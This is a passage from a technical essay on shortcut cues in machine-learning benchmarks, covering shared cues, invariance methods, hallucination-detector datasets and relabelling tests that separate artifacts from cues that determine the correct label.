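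Double rewriting can change the conclusions about real models. Reward models have a reputation for favouring long responses, but with double rewriting, Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggests. They also estimated that a reward model designed to reduce this preference had improved less than the plain comparison implied.

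## Cues shared by every source

Researchers can edit a cue only if they already suspect it. A gap in error rates between sources can lead them to suspect one, but a shared cue, which predicts the label equally well in every source, creates no such gap.

### Why the sources look alike

In the simple model used earlier, a language model follows a cue, which is right with probability p, on a share r of the items and answers a share q of the rest correctly. With r = 0.6 and q = 0.8, it scored 86% where p was 90% and 62% where p was 50%. Now let the cue be right on 90% of items in both sources. Accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 86%, in both. A model that ignores the cue and works out 86% of the answers has exactly the same scores, and so do many others:

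| Items on which the model follows the cue (r) | Accuracy on the rest (q) | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 60% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| 80% | 70% | 86% | 86% |
| 90% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

If there are two labels, the model in the last row is guessing whenever it doesn't follow the cue, so it has none of the intended capability. Every source with the same p gives the same equation, 0.9r + (1 − r)q = 0.86, so adding more of these sources can't determine the two unknowns, r and q.

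Held-out-source tests miss shared cues for the same reason. Suppose the phrase "it is important to note" also appeared in 90% of the faulty workbook answers and 10% of the correct ones. A program trained only on the workbook would learn that the phrase marks a faulty answer, and would then score 90% on the model-written answers. Training on the model-written answers and testing on the workbook would also give 90%, as would ordinary cross-validation. The program passes because good held-out accuracy is evidence only that a rule works in the sources at hand, and a rule based on a shared cue works in all of them.

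### The error of a rule that follows the cue

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, derives the same limit from a model of how a classifier learns. The label is +1 or −1, each half the time, and the cue is also +1 or −1. Their correlation in a source, ρ, is the average of cue × label. A cue that is right with probability p therefore has ρ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and a rule that follows it has the error rate

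1 − p = (1 − ρ) / 2.

A cue that is right 90% of the time has ρ = 0.8 and an error rate of 10%. The formula also covers linear classifiers that use both the cue and the intended evidence but give the cue more weight, because the cue then determines the output whenever the two disagree. The error rate of such a classifier differs between two sources by (ρ₁ − ρ₂) / 2, so comparing error rates can reveal only differences in ρ, however large ρ itself is.

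Li also derives when a classifier will rely on the cue. Let γ be the correlation, identical in every source, between the intended evidence and the label. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights relies on the cue if the average ρ of the training sources exceeds γ, and on the intended evidence if that average is below γ. Since only the average matters, a shared cue influences the classifier as much as one whose ρ varies around the same average.

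In one simulation, γ was 0.55 and the average ρ in training was 0.80. The formula gives these error rates for the two rules in a held-out source, with the first row added here for a shared cue:

| ρ in the held-out source | Error rate, following the cue | Error rate, using the intended evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |
| −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |

In the first two rows, a team that picked the rule with higher held-out accuracy would pick the shortcut. The shortcut scores lower than the intended rule only on a source where the cue is weaker than the intended evidence.

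The model assumes two binary features with independent errors, a linear classifier and, for the main result, unlimited data. Real benchmarks have many overlapping cues, so the threshold at γ is not a prediction about any particular benchmark. But the point about held-out accuracy requires only that the cue be equally reliable in every source.

### What invariance methods need

One family of training methods compares data sources, which its literature calls environments, and keeps only the features whose relationship to the label is the same in every source. These methods would therefore keep a shared cue. The conditions under which they work also indicate what a benchmark's builders would need to recognise such a cue.

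In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from a list of measured features. For every possible subset, their basic method fits a linear regression and tests whether the coefficients and the error distribution are the same in all environments. It then returns only the features that belong to every subset that passed.

The method assumes that some set of measured features determines the target in the same way in every environment, apart from random noise with the same distribution. The environments may change the features, but they can't directly change the target. Two sources that label the same answer by different standards would break this condition. Under these assumptions, researchers can set the risk of returning a wrong feature at, say, 5%. If the environments are identical, however, even the empty subset passes, so no feature belongs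 to every passing subset. The method then returns nothing, which avoids a false positive but leaves the cue unidentified.

Images and texts don't come with a list of meaningful features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore train a model to find its own. Let Φ be the part of the model that turns an input into features, w the classifier that uses those features, and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. The method is to

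minimise the sum of Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over all environments, with w the best possible classifier for Φ in each of them.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below 5, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agreed with the label on 75% of images. Colour agreed with the label on 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. Because of this difference, no classifier that uses colour is best in both environments, so the method can learn to ignore colour. If colour had agreed with the label on 85% of images in both, one classifier using both colour and shape would have been best in each, and the method would have given the same result as ordinary training.

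Their mathematical guarantee requires a linear relationship, noise that is independent of the intended features, and environments that differ enough from one another. Two random halves of one dataset don't differ enough, since both follow the same distribution. The number of environments the guarantee requires grows with the number of input dimensions, although two were often enough in their experiments.

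In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) work out exactly how many environments the method needs in a simpler case. They assume known environments, unlimited data and an input that is a linear mixture of normally distributed features. If the features that vary between environments have d dimensions, the method's best solution ignores them only when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer environments, none of them redundant, some solution that uses the varying features has a lower loss than one that ignores them.

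A small example with invented numbers illustrates why. Let a cue's strength be the distance its average moves with the label, and let both cues have the same spread everywhere:

| | Cue A | Cue B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Source 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Source 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither A nor B is equally strong in the first two sources, but their sum is, so with only those sources the sum behaves as a shared cue. The sum's strength differs in the third source, and no other weighting of A and B is equally strong in all three. A shared cue can therefore be a combination of features whose individual strengths vary between sources, rather than one recognisable feature. Texts can differ in far more than 18 ways, so even Fomin's 18 datasets of prompts may leave many such combinations undetected.

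Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, without the assumption of linearity, a classifier can score almost perfectly on the method's practical criterion and still rely on the varying features when applied to a source unlike those in training. They prove that such classifiers exist, but not that training usually produces them.

### Two explanations for the same data

All three of these analyses assume that someone has recorded which environment each item came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that without that record, or some other assumption or information, the data cannot reveal which features are stable. Their example has two binary features. Over the whole dataset, feature 1 agrees with the label on 75% of items and feature 2 on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. At least two histories could have produced exactly these data:

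| | Feature 1 agrees with the label | Feature 2 agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| History A: feature 1 determines the label, with noise | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% |
| History B: feature 2 determines the label, with noise | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments |

Once the environments are mixed in equal parts, the two histories give the same frequency for every combination of features and label. A method that sees only the mixture must make the same choice in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of the coloured digits, one in which shape was the stable feature and one in which colour was. In the test images, the other feature usually pointed to the wrong label:

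| Method | Knows the environments | Accuracy, shape is stable | Accuracy, colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Knowing the environments resolves the ambiguity here only because one feature's agreement with the label varies between them. If feature 1 agreed with the label on 75% of items in both environments and feature 2 on 85%, knowing the environments would not show which feature determines the label. A benchmark with a shared cue has the same problem, so someone has to use knowledge of the task to decide which feature is the intended evidence.

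A cue that is stable across sources may still vary across some other division of the items. Lin and colleagues propose using extra information, such as the date or place of each item, to search for a division in which the model's features become unstable. The method requires that the extra information not help predict the label once the intended features are known. It also requires that every unwanted cue's relationship to the label vary across at least one division based on that information.

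They tested it on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise a smile and gender was a misleading cue. In the worst test condition, accuracy was 47.6% both with ordinary training and with one extra annotation per photograph, but 67.3% with seven extra annotations. Invariant risk minimisation, given the gender labels, reached 75.0%. More kinds of information so improve the chance of finding a useful way to divide the data, but a division can still fail. Dividing ISOT by date failed because Reuters supplied all the genuine articles in every period.

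### Hallucination benchmarks with the answer in the prompt

Several sources can share a weakness because their builders used the same procedure. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. Many of the methods read the model's internal activations, in the hope that these differ when the model is making something up. In four of its six datasets, the prompt already contains the answer text. In the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, a model writes its answer freely, and a person or another model then labels it.

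Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a text-similarity baseline with no access to activations to check how well the wording alone predicts the label. The table compares its AUC with the AUCs of three detectors, all applied to Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is a classifier trained on the changes in activations between layers, Answer Expectation uses the activations just before and after the answer, and Activation Variance uses how much the activations vary across ten sampled answers.

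| Dataset | Answer in prompt | Text baseline | DRIFT | Answer Expectation | Activation Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Legal | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| RAGTruth | No | not given | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

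These figures conflict with the paper's summary, which gives the text baseline as about 0.50 on the last two datasets and places all 22 detectors between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. The baseline scores higher on HaluBench than on two of the datasets with the answer in the prompt. On RAGTruth, Activation Variance scores well above the stated range, and the detector PRISM scores below it, at 0.39.

The baseline is also unclear. Its published formula is the cosine similarity between the word counts of the hallucinated and reference answers, with rare words counting more. This gives one score per pair of answers, but an AUC requires one per answer. If both answers in each pair received the same score, the hallucinated and correct answers would have identical sets of scores, and the AUC would be exactly 0.5.

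The published 0.98 must therefore come from some other rule, which the paper does not state. A classifier trained on the words of single answers would be a proper restricted-input predictor. A rule that compares each answer with the reference would be using the answer key, but then its score of only 0.69 on TruthfulQA would be hard to explain. Until the rule is known, the baseline is weak evidence of a cue that a detector could use.

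Hussain and Kantarcioglu found stronger evidence when they replaced HaluEval's prepared answers with freely generated ones. DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. A cue may not explain the whole drop, since a model's own mistakes may be subtler than the false answers ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval. But comparing only the four datasets with prepared answers could not have revealed the drop, because none of them contains freely generated answers.

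Such a comparison would also have been misleading about the other detectors. Answer Expectation scores only 0.57 on RAGTruth, but it is nearly perfect on three of the four datasets, and a reader might attribute its lower score on TruthfulQA to harder questions. (Its 0.97 on HaluBench is puzzling, since the paper says the method needs the answer in the prompt.) Activation Variance looks mediocre on the four datasets but has the highest RAGTruth score of any detector.

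However, a held-out-source test within the four datasets would have given reason to doubt DRIFT. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.60. The datasets share a procedure, but the cues it left apparently differ, at least in the form that DRIFT learned. The transfer experiment must also have differed from the main one in some way, because DRIFT's AUC was only 0.64 even when it was trained and tested on HaluEval.

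### Breaking the pattern

Photographs of cardboard boxes contain a cleaner example of a shared cue. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many training images in the "carton" class carry a Chinese watermark with the name of a box factory or a contact person. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same kind of watermark in LAION, a web collection of up to two billion images. When they added a watermark to ImageNet's test images, two CLIP models trained on LAION rather than ImageNet recognised 12 and 16 percentage points more of the cartons. LAION is far larger than ImageNet but still contains the cue, because both were collected from the web.

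A set of images without the watermark exposed the cue. None of ImageNet's own test images of cartons has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of test images overall. With a watermark on every test image, the model's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell to 49.4%.

The most general remedy is therefore a new source made by a different process, which can work even if nobody suspects the cue. A new publisher or topic may not be enough, as Fomin found when holding out AdvBench while the similar HarmBench stayed in training. The cue's reliability also has to differ considerably between the old and new sources. In the simple model with r = 0.6, a new source where the cue is right on 80% of items instead of 90% produces a gap of only 6 points. With 300 items in each source, that is about the size of the 95% margin of error. A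 slight difference in difficulty between the sources could also hide such a gap or produce one.

If researchers already suspect a cue, they can compare a model's errors on items where the cue points to the right answer with its errors on items from the same source where the cue points to the wrong one. This works no matter how similar the sources are. If the cue is right on 90% of items, a benchmark of 1,000 items contains 100 where it is wrong. If the cue is always right, researchers have to write items where it is wrong or edit existing ones.

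Restricted-input predictors don't depend on differences between sources either. A program that sees only the shared phrase scores 90% on both chemistry sources, against a baseline of 50%. The builders should therefore run such predictors even when every model's scores are the same across sources.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

Once the builders have found a shared cue, balancing it across labels may not solve the problem, as an older experiment on image classifiers suggests. Li and colleagues pasted cars onto backgrounds and added a second object to each picture, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the added object each matched the type of car in 95% of training images.

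They then trained ResNet-50 in several ways. The table gives its accuracy on a mixture like the training data, and the change in accuracy on images where the background, the object or both did not match the car. "Balanced" means that they resampled the training images so that the cue no longer predicted the label:

| Training data | Accuracy | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
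|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing one cue removed its effect but more than tripled the loss from the other. Three other methods that used labels for only one cue showed the same pattern, usually to a lesser degree.

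Li and colleagues conclude that fixing one shortcut amplifies the other, but part of the increase has a simpler explanation. With the original training data, a misleading object lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 11.2 points if the background matched, because the background still pointed to the right answer. If the background was also misleading, the object lowered accuracy by another 54 points. After balancing for background, a misleading object lowered accuracy by about 36 points in either case. The classifier may have given the object no more weight than before, and only lost the background cue that had been correcting its errors. This does not fully explain what happened after balancing for object instead. A misleading background lowered accuracy by at most 58 points before that change and about 60 afterwards, so reliance on the background probably did not fall, and may have risen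 slightly.

The first row of the table matters most for detection. A test that changed only the object would have shown a loss of 11 points, which would have looked like a minor problem, although the two cues together accounted for 69 points. When a benchmark has several shared cues, researchers need items that isolate each cue and items on which all the known cues point to the wrong label.

Balancing both cues nearly eliminated the losses but reduced overall accuracy to 71.1%. Only 0.25% of the training images had neither cue matching, so equalising the groups meant discarding most of the data. Li and colleagues did better by altering the images instead and training a separate final layer for each kind of alteration. Combining the layers' outputs kept accuracy at 96.7% and limited the loss on images where neither cue matched to 5.9 points. This method required knowing both cues in advance.

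## Cues that determine the correct label

A classifier that relies on a factory's watermark to identify cartons is taking a shortcut, because the watermark doesn't make an object a carton. Other features look just as superficial but do change the correct label, such as the word "not" in natural language inference, where a model compares a hypothesis with a premise. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise only because of "not", and replacing that word with "also" removes the contradiction.

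Another such feature is word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. McCoy and colleagues built the HANS dataset to catch models that rely on it. Yet the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" partly because both sentences mention the same people and the same act. If the hypothesis said "teacher" instead of "actor", or "liked" instead of "paid", it would no longer follow from the premise.

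A cue that determines the correct label can help predict it in every source, and a model without access to that cue will be less accurate. The same is true of an artifact that every source shares. The strength of the association doesn't distinguish the cue from the artifact either, since even a perfect correlation can be spurious, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out.

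### Three ways to link a feature and a label

To tell whether a feature is a shortcut or determines the correct label, researchers have to know or assume how it became linked to the label. The feature may cause the label, as when someone reads a finished sentence and calls it a contradiction because it contains "not". It may also result from the label, as when a critic decides to give a film two stars and then writes that it is dull.

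The way the data were collected may also link a cue and the correct label. In the chemistry example, one prompt caused both the mistakes and the phrase "it is important to note". Selection can have the same effect. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many reviews, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the data.

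| Link | Comparing sources | Removing the feature | Editing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature causes the label ("not") | It can predict the label everywhere, but how well depends on how writers use it | Accuracy falls, in new sources too | The correct label often changes |
| The label causes the feature ("dull") | It predicts the label wherever the label has this effect | Accuracy falls, in new sources too | The recorded label stays the same, but a reader may choose another |
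| Data collection links them (the chemistry phrase) | It predicts the label only in sources collected in a similar way | Accuracy falls where the link holds and may rise where it is reversed | The correct label stays the same |

If all the sources were collected in the same way, only the last column distinguishes an artifact from a cue that determines the label. The cues in the middle row are legitimate evidence, even though removing them doesn't change the facts behind the label. Deleting "dull" from a review doesn't change the two stars that the critic gave, and painting over a shadow on an X-ray doesn't remove the disease. A useful test for these cues is whether a competent reader who had only the edited item would give a different verdict.

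The links can also occur together. When SNLI's workers had to write a contradiction, they chose "nobody" because of the label, and the word helped make the sentence a contradiction. The error text in ALFAgent may similarly mix openly stated mistakes with traces of the script.

### When a prediction should stay the same

Veitch and colleagues start from a property Z that should not influence a model's predictions. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

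f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. If Z is a film's genre, for example, swapping a comedy actor's name for a romance actor's should not change the predicted rating.

It is sometimes unclear whether a property should influence a model's prediction. Suppose a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's enthusiasm. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model that ignored everything enthusiasm affects would lose that evidence. Veitch and colleagues therefore call an association between Z and the label purely spurious only if, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not affect contains all the text's information about the label. They leave the analyst to judge whether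 any other dependence is acceptable.

Researchers rarely have both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derive checks for ordinary data, and the right check depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the text, an invariant model's predictions must be unrelated to Z among items with the same label. If the text causes the label and a common cause links the label to Z, predictions must be unrelated to Z over all items. Suppose Z is genre, and 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films have good ratings. A perfect model predicts good ratings for 80% and 40% of them, so it passes the first check but fails the second, and someone who wrongly assumed the second structure would reject it. A model can also pass the right check without being invariant.

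Mistaking a label-determining cue for a shortcut can make a correction method remove information the model needs. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use one model to rewrite a text with each possible value of a shortcut, then average another model's predictions over the versions. For example, if the task is to recognise a person's occupation from a biography and the shortcut is gender, the rewriting changes names and pronouns but not the description of the job. The method relies on the explicit assumption that the edits leave all label-relevant content unchanged, which would be false if someone entered "not" as the shortcut. If a model gave "contradiction" a probability of 95% for a sentence with "not" and 5% for the same sentence without it, averaging would give 50% for both.

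### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), some of whom also developed contrast sets, take a much stricter view of single words. In *Competency Problems*, they argue that no word in a test of language understanding should predict the label by itself. With two labels, each word should appear equally often with both. They accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews. But a competent speaker knows that the word can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences, so a test of competence should not reward a model for reacting to the word alone.

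They provide a statistical test. If a word occurs n times, a share p of its occurrences carries a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, then

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Because Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 1,000 times exceeds it if more than 41% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 100,000 times needs only 34.1%. Even "for" and "to" count as artifacts on this test. Such words affect models. When the researchers gave a model trained on SNLI only a single word, it assigned entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated.

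One task is to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. When the verb is "have" and the phrase begins with "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun. Gardner and colleagues make an exception for this pattern, which they do not regard as an artifact because it follows from English grammar. But the test itself cannot identify such exceptions.

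*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that this demand can conflict with counterfactual invariance. Its example uses sentences that praise or criticise a food, such as "The pizza is delicious". Suppose half of all the sentences are positive, 80% of those about pizza are positive, and a negation, as in "The sushi isn't disappointing", appears in 10% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones.

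| Word | Share of its sentences that are positive | Does changing it alter the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|
| pizza | 80% | No |
| isn't | 50% | Yes |
| delicious | 90% | Yes |

Under the rule that no word should predict the label, "pizza" and "delicious" are problems but "isn't" is acceptable, even though changing "isn't" reverses the sentiment. Invariance is appropriate only for "pizza". To make all three words uninformative, dataset builders would have to balance the foods and also negate half of all sentences, so that people wrote "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious". Eisenstein considers this implausible for real language and recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which predict the label but do not affect it. He also notes that neither criterion justifies objecting to "not" while accepting "delicious".

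*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) adds that balancing can remove too little or too much. In its smallest example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". If the builders also balance the pairs this way, a model has nothing left to learn from them.

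### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues describe a cue by two probabilities, which they take from the theory of causation:

- Necessity is the probability that the correct label would change if another value replaced the cue, given that the item has the cue and the label in question.
- Sufficiency is the probability that adding the cue would produce that label, given that the item has neither.

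A director's name in a film review has almost no necessity or sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to the sentiment. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review will probably make it positive, so that sentence has high sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues place "not" and word overlap in a third group, with high necessity and low sufficiency. A model has to use these cues together with the rest of the text.

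To estimate how often each cue was necessary for the correct label, they had a language model replace the cue with something else that fitted, then labelled the results themselves. The label changed in 80% of cases for negation, 70% for word overlap and 0% for punctuation. With only 20 examples, the 95% confidence interval for negation is about 56% to 94%, still far above the 0% for punctuation.

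Under this definition of sufficiency, a cue can score 1 without determining the label by itself. In one artificial task, a certain symbol always reverses the label. Its sufficiency is 1 because adding it to an item with either label always produces the other, but its presence alone doesn't indicate which label is correct. A simpler check on whether a cue is enough by itself is whether it occurs with more than one correct label.

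Necessary cues make it harder to measure cue reliance. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on MultiNLI, on two sets of pairs with high overlap. On HANS, it scored 99.9% when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 56.2% when it did not. On high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI, it scored 97.1% and 93.6%. Under the earlier formula for comparing items within a source, the model follows overlap on 44% of items when the estimate is computed from HANS and 4% when it is computed from MultiNLI. The HANS pairs that break the overlap rule also contain constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives, so part of the 44% may reflect unfamiliar grammar.

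Even a necessary cue can become a shortcut. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained a small Llama model on inference pairs in which overlap predicted the correct label 99% of the time. The model scored 95.75% on pairs where overlap predicted the correct label and 81.05% on a balanced set where overlap did not predict the label. If the two sets were equally hard, the model followed overlap on about 29% of items.

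Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) do not accept these cues as legitimate. In *UNMASK*, they describe negation and overlap as logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. They asked GPT-4o to remove such features from inference pairs without changing the label. When the edits removed negation from the hypothesis, the probability BERT assigned to contradiction fell by 7.9 points on average. That is an upper limit for the effect of negation, because some edits also removed other features. A human reviewer found that the label was unchanged in 45 of 50 edited pairs.

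This is compatible with the 80% figure for negation because the edits were different. Joshi and colleagues replaced the cue with another word, whereas GPT-4o could reword the whole sentence to preserve its meaning, and a second model rejected any edit that seemed to change the label. Although people can express a contradiction without "not", the word can still matter in a sentence that contains it. The GPT-4o procedure tests whether a model depends on particular wording, but it cannot test whether the cue determines the label because it discards the edits that would show this.

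### Changing the cue and asking people again

The deciding test is to change only the cue and have people relabel the item without knowing its old label. The steps are:

1. Choose items that contain the cue, including some with each label.
2. Change the cue and as little else as possible.
3. Mix the edited items with unedited ones and give them to people who do not know which cue is under test. Each person sees only one version of an item.
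4. Compare how often the new label differs from the old one in the two groups.

The unedited items measure ordinary disagreement. If the label changes on 70% of the edited items and 10% of the unedited ones, the edit accounts for roughly 60 of those 70 percentage points.

Here is the test on four answers from the chemistry example, two with the familiar phrase and two with "not":

| Original answer | Label | Edited answer | New label |
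|---|---|---|---|
| It is important to note that sodium reacts with water. | Correct | Sodium reacts with water. | Correct |
| It is important to note that helium burns in air. | Faulty | Helium burns in air. | Faulty |
| Helium does not burn in air. | Correct | Helium burns in air. | Faulty |
| Sodium does not react with water. | Faulty | Sodium reacts with water. | Correct |

Each cue occurs once with each label, so counting labels would not distinguish the two cues. Relabelling the answers after removing each cue does distinguish them, because removing the phrase changes neither label, while removing "not" changes both. A model that marks chemistry answers therefore has to use "not". But a program that calls every answer containing "not" faulty gets only one of the last two original answers right, and it would be taking a shortcut even though "not" is a legitimate cue.

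If removing a cue changes the correct label, that is stronger evidence that the cue matters than an unchanged label is that it doesn't. A review that calls a film superb, moving and brilliant remains favourable without any one of those words, but all three are good evidence of the writer's opinion. Researchers can change all such words together, or add one to a neutral text to see whether the label changes. The edit must not alter anything else that affects the label. If a rewriting model corrects a chemical error while removing a phrase, the label will change for a reason unrelated to the phrase.

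### False alarms

A legitimate cue can make sources look different even if the model takes no shortcut. Suppose a model marks 95% of chemistry answers correctly when they contain no "not", but only 80% when they do, because negated statements are harder. "Not" appears in 10% of the answers in source 1 and 60% in source 2. The model's accuracy is

- 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 95% = 93.5% in source 1, and
- 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 95% = 86% in source 2.

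The gap of 7.5 points comes entirely from the frequency of "not". A restricted-input predictor could make the false alarm more convincing. If 80% of the answers containing "not" are faulty in source 1 and 50% in source 2, a predictor that checks only for "not" will also do better on source 1, as it would if "not" were an artifact.

Researchers can check this by splitting each source into four groups, based on whether the answer contains "not" and whether it is faulty, and comparing the model's accuracy on matching groups. If the model is equally accurate on matching groups, the accuracy gap between the sources disappears once both have the same mixture of groups. The comparison would also expose a program that calls every answer with "not" faulty, because it would score 100% on the faulty answers that contain the word and 0% on the correct ones that do.

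Held-out-source tests can also wrongly suggest that a model has learned a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs with high overlap, after balancing the labels so that overlap could not predict them. The model still did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially where the hypothesis followed from the premise. Labeling those pairs requires different knowledge, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. When the groups differed only in whether the hypothesis ended in two exclamation marks, a model trained on one group did almost as well on the other.

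### Why deleting these cues does harm

If the chemistry team deleted "not" from the last two answers in the table and kept their labels, "Helium burns in air" would count as correct and "Sodium reacts with water" as faulty. If the team discarded the answers instead, the benchmark would no longer test whether a model understands negation. Gardner and colleagues warn that filtering out biased items could cause a similar loss by effectively removing a word like "nobody" from a dataset.

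Deleting the cue from a model's activations can also remove information the model needs. Joshi and colleagues deleted word overlap by repeatedly projecting out the directions that revealed it. Once a linear probe had difficulty detecting overlap, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise. Removing information about exclamation marks had little effect. In Fomin's projection experiment, removing directions that identified the source slightly lowered held-out accuracy and may also have removed some legitimate evidence.

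Ravuru and Srivastava report even clearer losses in accuracy. Erasing the directions associated with words like "terrible" and "superb" lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDb film reviews from 92.1% to 72.2% in a single training run. Erasing the features for negation, overlap and length lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. The method may have removed more than the intended features, so these losses do not measure how much legitimate evidence each feature provides.

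Balancing a necessary cue across labels is safer than deleting it, because the model must learn how the cue combines with its context. But balancing doesn't remove the cue from the model. Joshi and colleagues tested three kinds of training meant to reduce RoBERTa's reliance on overlap. By their main measure, overlap was at least as easy to extract from the model's activations after training as before. Finding such a cue with a probe is therefore not evidence that the training failed.

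### When the purpose of the benchmark decides

Relabelling settles what determines the correct answer to a given question, but the benchmark's builders still have to choose the question. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation spurious. The most common reason was that the correlation does not hold on new data (44%). Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or unlike what a person would use (18%). Only 4% used a causal definition. A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards but not by another. For example, bright nights predict large tides because the phase of the moon affects both. The link isn't causal, but it is stable enough to use in a forecast.

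The metal token that reveals which hospital took an X-ray is a similar case. Painting over it would not change a radiologist's diagnosis, so it is an artifact in a test of reading X-rays. But a hospital's usual pneumonia rate is sound evidence for forecasting how many patients will have pneumonia.

A default assumption can be useful knowledge in one test and a shortcut in another. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the question of who is president of the United States, which has a different answer if the context is the year 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Naming the current president is correct in a general knowledge test that gives no context, but it is a shortcut in a reading test if the model ignores the passage. Balancing the data until all answers are equally likely would remove both the shortcut and the knowledge.

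Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet picture labelled "tench", a kind of fish, which shows a person posing with a catch. The person is irrelevant if the task is to identify the fish, but part of the answer if the task is to describe the scene.

In safety benchmarks, a single sentence can contain both a cue that determines the correct label and one that only accompanies it. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals always predicted the label in the safety part of RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of several responses. If a request is dangerous, refusing it may be what makes a response better, while the apology is only phrasing. Benchmark builders can separate the two by removing the apology from some responses and the refusal from others, then asking people which response they prefer.
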